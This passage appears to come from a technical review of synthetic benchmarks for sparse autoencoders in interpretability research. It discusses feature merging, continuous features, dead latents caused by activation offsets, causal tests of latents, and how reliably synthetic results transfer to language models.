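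Similar directions should make features harder for an SAE to separate. Suppose two features have strength 1 and a cosine of c, and a single latent points halfway between them. When only one of them fires, the latent leaves (1 − c)/2 of its squared length unexplained:

| Cosine between the features | Left unexplained | Latent's cosine with each feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.87 |
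| 0.8 | 10% | 0.95 |

Merging therefore adds less error when the features point in similar directions, and is harder to detect. Under the common cutoff of 0.8, the merged latent counts as a match for both features once their cosine similarity c exceeds 0.28. With random directions, c is almost always far below that. Prieto and colleagues suggest using BOWS to test SAEs but haven't done so, so nobody has measured how much this effect matters in practice.

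### Circles, maps and other continuous features

In the usual generator, each feature also has one direction and is either on or off. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the months and the days of the week as circles. A circle can arise in two ways, which require different synthetic data.

Co-occurrence can arrange feature directions in a circle. In Wikipedia text, January appears more often with December and February than with August, so the month directions in the BOWS autoencoder form a circle. Each month is still a separate on-off feature, so an ordinary generator could imitate the circle if its maker chose suitable directions and correlations.

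The other way is through a quantity that varies continuously. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to output the direction of one American city from another, such as north-west. No city appeared with any other more often than expected by chance, yet the network's representations of the cities formed a map. When they kept only the two map coordinates and replaced the rest of each city's representation with its average, accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. Removing the coordinates reduced it to 22%, about what guessing among four quadrants would give. This network therefore uses the coordinates, which a list of on-off city features would miss.

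An SAE can represent such a quantity in many ways. Take points spread evenly around a circle, and an SAE with n evenly spaced latents of which only one can fire. The average share of the squared length that it fails to explain is

½ · [1 − sin(2π/n) / (2π/n)]

The error is 18% with four latents, 5% with eight, 1.3% with 16 and 0.3% with 32. Each doubling removes about three quarters of the remaining error, so a large SAE could use many latents on one circle. If two latents can fire together, four are enough to reconstruct every point exactly, one in each direction along two perpendicular axes. Neither solution is wrong by MCC's standard, because the circle has no set of true directions for the latents to match.

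Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add curved features to their benchmark but note that SAEs are hard to evaluate on them. They also want to include a structure proposed by Fel and colleagues (2025), in which the softmax in a transformer's attention layers leads to representations shaped like polytopes, solids with flat sides. The benchmark could imitate this with a soft version of mutual exclusion, in which sibling features share a fixed total instead of one switching the others off.

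### A large constant offset

In some networks, a few dimensions of the activation have large values that barely change from one input to the next. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that these dimensions can kill most of an SAE's latents before training starts. They measure the offset as

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where μ is the average activation and σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. Before training, a latent with encoder weights w receives the input

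w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The first term is the same for every activation. If it is so negative that the second term can never make up for it, the latent never fires. In a TopK SAE, a latent can also die because others with a larger constant term always beat it. For random weights and 100,000 test activations, the expected shares of dead latents are

Φ(−4.26/γ) because of the ReLU

Φ(t − 4.26/γ) in a TopK SAE, when γ is large

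where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and t depends on the share of latents that can fire. For 64 of 8,192 latents, t is about 2.42.

Simon and colleagues tested this on a small synthetic dataset with 100 features in 50 dimensions, five of them active per sample. They added a constant of varying size to one dimension. The share of dead latents rose steadily with γ, staying close to the ReLU formula's values throughout and to the TopK formula's above a γ of about 3. They then measured γ in 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genome models. Its rank correlation with the share of dead latents was 0.82 for deaths caused by the ReLU and 0.89 for those caused by TopK. For AlphaFold3, a protein-structure model with a γ of about 15, the TopK formula gives 98% dead latents, matching their measurement. For the protein model ESM3, with a γ of 8, it gives 97%, but they measured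 83%. Occasional extreme activations can rescue latents that the formula counts as dead.

Training revives these latents only slowly, because the SAE's bias has to learn the offset. Setting the bias to the centre of the activations from the start avoids the problem. At a γ of 40 on the synthetic data, this raised MMCS from 0.38 to 0.97. On ESM3, an SAE with 2,048 latents and a centred bias captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while one with 8,192 latents and no centring captured 73.

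The omission matters little for the language models that most synthetic datasets imitate. GPT-2 and Pythia have small offsets, and centring barely changed their SAEs. A rough calculation from SynthSAEBench-16k's settings gives a γ well below 1, where the formula predicts almost no deaths from the ReLU. But Simon and colleagues didn't include Gemma or Llama, so their results don't show whether the benchmark is equally realistic for those models.

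Centring alone doesn't always prevent dead latents. In the genome model Evo1, four of 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance, and 73% of latents were still dead at the start after centring. Equalising the variance across components fixed this. Random feature directions spread variance much more evenly. In SynthSAEBench-16k, the most common feature contributes only about 1% of the variance.

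### Tokens that depend on their neighbours

The generators described so far draw every sample independently, but in text a topic can last for paragraphs, and Altmann and colleagues found that words recur in bursts. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) lists structure across tokens among the things toy models lack. None of the datasets covered here varies this structure, so any claim about its effect has to rest on argument.

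Suppose a feature fires on 1% of tokens, in runs that last ten tokens on average. A million tokens then contain about 10,000 firings, the same as if the tokens were independent, but only about 1,000 separate runs. An ordinary SAE processes each activation by itself, and its expected loss depends only on how common each activation is, so the order of the tokens doesn't change which dictionary is best.

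When a feature fires in runs of tokens, as it can in real text, an SAE can learn less about it from a finite sample. If a rare feature fires 200 times in the training data, in runs of ten, those firings come from only about 20 contexts. The SAE may then learn whatever else is active in those contexts as part of the feature. Rare features should therefore be easier to learn from synthetic data with independent samples than from the same number of firings in real text. For common features, the difference is probably small.

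### Features that nothing uses

Synthetic activations don't feed into later layers as a language model's activations do. A researcher can therefore check whether a latent has the right direction and fires at the right times, but not whether changing it would change a model's behaviour in the expected way. Synthetic data also can't be used to check tests that need text or a model to edit, so *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* leaves two SAEBench tests out of its synthetic part. One has a language model describe latents in words, which requires text. The other, RAVEL, edits a fact about one subject in a model and checks that related facts stay the same.

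Bal added a reader by training a small network of the kind Elhage and colleagues used, which compresses 32 features into eight dimensions and reconstructs them through a ReLU. The network learned to represent 22 of the features well and dropped the other ten. Bal then trained two TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the eight-dimensional activations, one with four active latents per sample and the other with 13. Each feature fires in 5% of samples, so only about one of the 22 is active on average, and 13 active latents is far too many.

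For each feature, Bal found the latent with the closest direction, ignoring sign, and ran two tests. In the first, Bal set the latent to zero when only that feature was present and measured how much the network's output for the feature fell. In the second, Bal forced the latent on when the feature was absent and measured how much the output rose.

The abstract of *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports that up to 77% of features that passed a cosine cutoff of 0.90 had a latent with no causal effect. The paper's results don't support that figure. In the SAE with 13 active latents, 17 of all 22 matched latents (77%) never fired for their feature, but the text names only one of the 17 as having passed the cutoff. In a rerun with stricter control of randomness, three of the 18 features that passed had latents that never fired. For the SAE with four active latents, the count was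 two of 22.

All five cases have the same cause. The network had stored pairs of features in almost exactly opposite directions. The SAE learned one latent for each pair, and that latent fired for one feature and never for the other. Because the score ignored sign, the latent counted as a nearly perfect match for both, with a cosine of up to 0.9998.

Comparing when latents and features fire would have exposed all five cases without a causal test, as would a score that keeps the sign, such as MMCS. The causal tests also showed that forcing the latent to a negative value raises the output for the neglected feature, with little effect on others. But the SAE's encoder can never produce a negative value, so the SAE itself never uses the latent this way.

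The usual datasets will still almost always miss this failure, which can occur in a trained network, because their random directions almost never form opposite pairs in a high-dimensional space. Bal also looked for silent latents in a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using example sentences for 83 concepts. Only seven concepts had a latent above a looser cutoff of 0.5, and one of those seven latents never fired for its concept. With so few cases, the true share of silent latents could be below 1% or above 50%.

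### Feeding artificial activations to GPT-2

A more direct test of artificial activations is to put them into a real model and check whether it responds as it does to its own activations. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) did this at an early layer of GPT-2 Small in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They started from a real activation, moved it step by step towards a target, and measured how far the model's final activations moved. The final activations usually change slowly at first, then sharply faster. This acceleration comes earlier when the target is another real activation than when it is a random point with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

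They built three kinds of artificial target from SAE latents. Each kept the latent values of a real activation but assigned them to different latents. The first used random latents, and the second used latents that fire about as often as the originals. The third also imitated the angles between the strongest latent and the others. The table compares the position of the steepest change for each kind with that for real targets, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This statistic is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

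| Target | Steps of fixed length | Steps as a share of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random point | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Random latents | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Latents with similar frequencies | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Similar frequencies and angles | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that real activations aren't just a "bag of SAE latents", because matching frequencies and angles makes the artificial ones much more realistic. The first column supports this, but in the second, where the steps are proportional to the distance, random latents do about as well as the carefully chosen ones. Much of the advantage in the first column is probably due to the third method placing its targets at a more realistic distance from the starting point.

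Giglemiani and colleagues' other experiment gives better evidence that synthetic activations lack some of the structure of real ones. Real activations sit on plateaus, where small changes have little effect on the model's output. Synthetic activations with matched frequencies and angles had plateaus no larger than those of random points, and the ones with only matched frequencies had even smaller plateaus. The SAE's reconstruction error explained little of the gap between real and synthetic activations. The experiment didn't control which latents fire together, so unrealistic combinations are one possible cause.

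These activations were already more realistic than the usual synthetic data, since their directions came from an SAE trained on the model and their strengths from real activations. SynthSAEBench-16k matches only the length of real activations, but the study shows that matching even their mean and covariance is not enough to make GPT-2 respond to artificial activations as it does to real ones. The study covers only one layer and prompts of ten tokens.

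### Networks with a partial answer key

Trained networks for which researchers know some of the features fall between synthetic data and language models. A network trained on chess moves has to track the board, and the rules determine which piece is on each square. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs on such networks. The best SAEs scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board from latents that reliably indicate its properties, compared with 0.98 for supervised probes. SAEs trained on a network with random weights scored 0.01, so the test can distinguish learned features from chance, unlike several of the usual language-model metrics.

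However, the network may represent strategic ideas that aren't on the list used to score SAEs, and may not represent some that are. Probes did poorly on 6 of 15 strategic concepts, so an SAE may have missed those because the network doesn't represent them. Some properties are also easy to predict without a representation of the board. SAEs on the network's first layer scored 0.52 when the test included pieces still on their starting squares, but 0.01 when it excluded them.

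A network trained on a formal language would also provide a partial answer key, because the grammar determines which properties matter. Researchers have used a task in which GPT-2 Small must predict who receives something in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They know how the model's output should change when the names change, so they can test whether editing a few latents has the same effect. As Shi and colleagues point out, success shows that the latents can control the behaviour but doesn't prove that they match the model's features.

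### Is failure on synthetic data a bad sign?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso answer the objection that synthetic data are too simple by calling their benchmark a lower-bound test. They argue that an SAE design that fails even when features are linear by construction is unlikely to work on a language model.

Besides linear features, this argument requires that the benchmark be no harder than a language model in other respects, and that the failure come from the SAE's design rather than a poor choice of training settings. Choi and colleagues' results show why the benchmark's difficulty matters. All 16 of their datasets have linear features, but TopK's MCC ranges from 0.98 to 0.18. Failure on the hardest of these datasets is weak evidence that an SAE would fail on the easiest, and nobody knows which dataset is closest to a language model.

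Synthetic data could be harder than real data in several ways. Korznikov and colleagues' features are probably more crowded than Gemma's. In most of SynthSAEBench-16k's trees, the root almost never fires without a child, so an SAE gains little by learning the root separately. In BOWS, related words strengthen one another's signals, and an SAE's encoder might be able to use this context to detect a feature it would otherwise miss. Datasets with random feature directions lack this possible help. But similar directions would also make it easier for an SAE to merge features, so leaving them out could make the synthetic data either harder or easier overall.

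Such a test might wrongly reject the ReLU SAE. It did badly on Choi and colleagues' steepest power law, but on Pythia-160M its latent values agreed across training runs better than TopK's did, so the synthetic failure might not carry over. Some of that failure may also have come from poor optimisation, which would violate the second condition.

A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. If a design fails across a wide range of plausible settings, even when properly tuned for each, there is good reason to doubt it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began to test this by varying their generator's settings, but they mostly changed one property at a time and kept the rest of the benchmark, usually including its strict hierarchy.

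Because no SAE recovered the benchmark's features perfectly, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training, rather than in nonlinear features, which are often suggested as the reason SAEs fail on language models. The benchmark shows that SAEs can fail even when every feature is linear, so a failure on a language model is not by itself evidence against linearity. But the benchmark can't rule out nonlinear features as a further cause. The recommended SAEs are also too narrow to represent every feature, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard recovering clean features despite this as the goal. That is reasonable, but the MCC ceiling of about 0.87 indicates that part of the shortfall comes from the width and the reconstruction loss, which would affect any SAE design.

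### Settings that nobody can measure

Whether the benchmark is easier than a language model depends on the number of features and their levels of overlap, correlation and hierarchy, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso admit they can't calibrate. They also warn of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to include.

These unknowns depend on one another. For example, comparing the benchmark's overlap with that of a billion features in Gemma 2 2B assumes that the model has that many features and that their directions are random. If related features cluster as they do in BOWS, the closest neighbours could overlap much more, even if there were far fewer features. Frequencies and correlations measured with SAEs can't resolve these unknowns, because the measurements depend on the SAEs being tested.

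Researchers can measure some properties without knowing the features, such as the offset γ, the distribution of variance across principal components, and the number of latents that die during training. A generator that failed to match these would be unrealistic. Conjecture found such a mismatch in 2022, when its plots for a language model looked nothing like those for its synthetic data. A match wouldn't prove that the features are right, because different sets of features can produce the same statistics, but requiring one would rule out many settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest testing theories of representation in a similar way, by building a generator for each theory, training SAEs on its data, and comparing the training with what happens on a language model.

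### Checking synthetic results on language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a complement to tests on language models. Researchers would use it to try out designs quickly and find out why they fail, then check the promising ones on a language model with a suite such as SAEBench. This approach is sensible even if the benchmark isn't a true lower bound.

Benchmarks on language models are often too noisy to confirm a small improvement found on synthetic data. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* compares four versions of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B, each trained from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 metrics could reliably distinguish the versions, and four of those measured reconstruction, which is a poor guide to feature quality. The other three were RAVEL's disentanglement score and two settings of the 113-task version of sparse probing.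 On several other metrics, a different version scored best for each of the three starting points. Rankings from different metrics were moderately correlated for very different SAEs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the average was only 0.08 for the four similar versions.

A large improvement on synthetic data could therefore show up in these tests, but noise could easily hide a small one. The tests are also hard to validate on a language model, so Chanin used synthetic data to check them. If a design does well on the synthetic benchmark and badly on SAEBench, either result could be misleading.

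Researchers can check some synthetic results in real models without a measure of SAE quality. Simon and colleagues used synthetic data to work out how an offset causes dead latents, then tested the prediction in real models by measuring the offset and counting dead latents, neither of which required knowing the true features. A claim that one SAE design recovers more features than another is much harder to check, because nobody can observe the true features of a language model.
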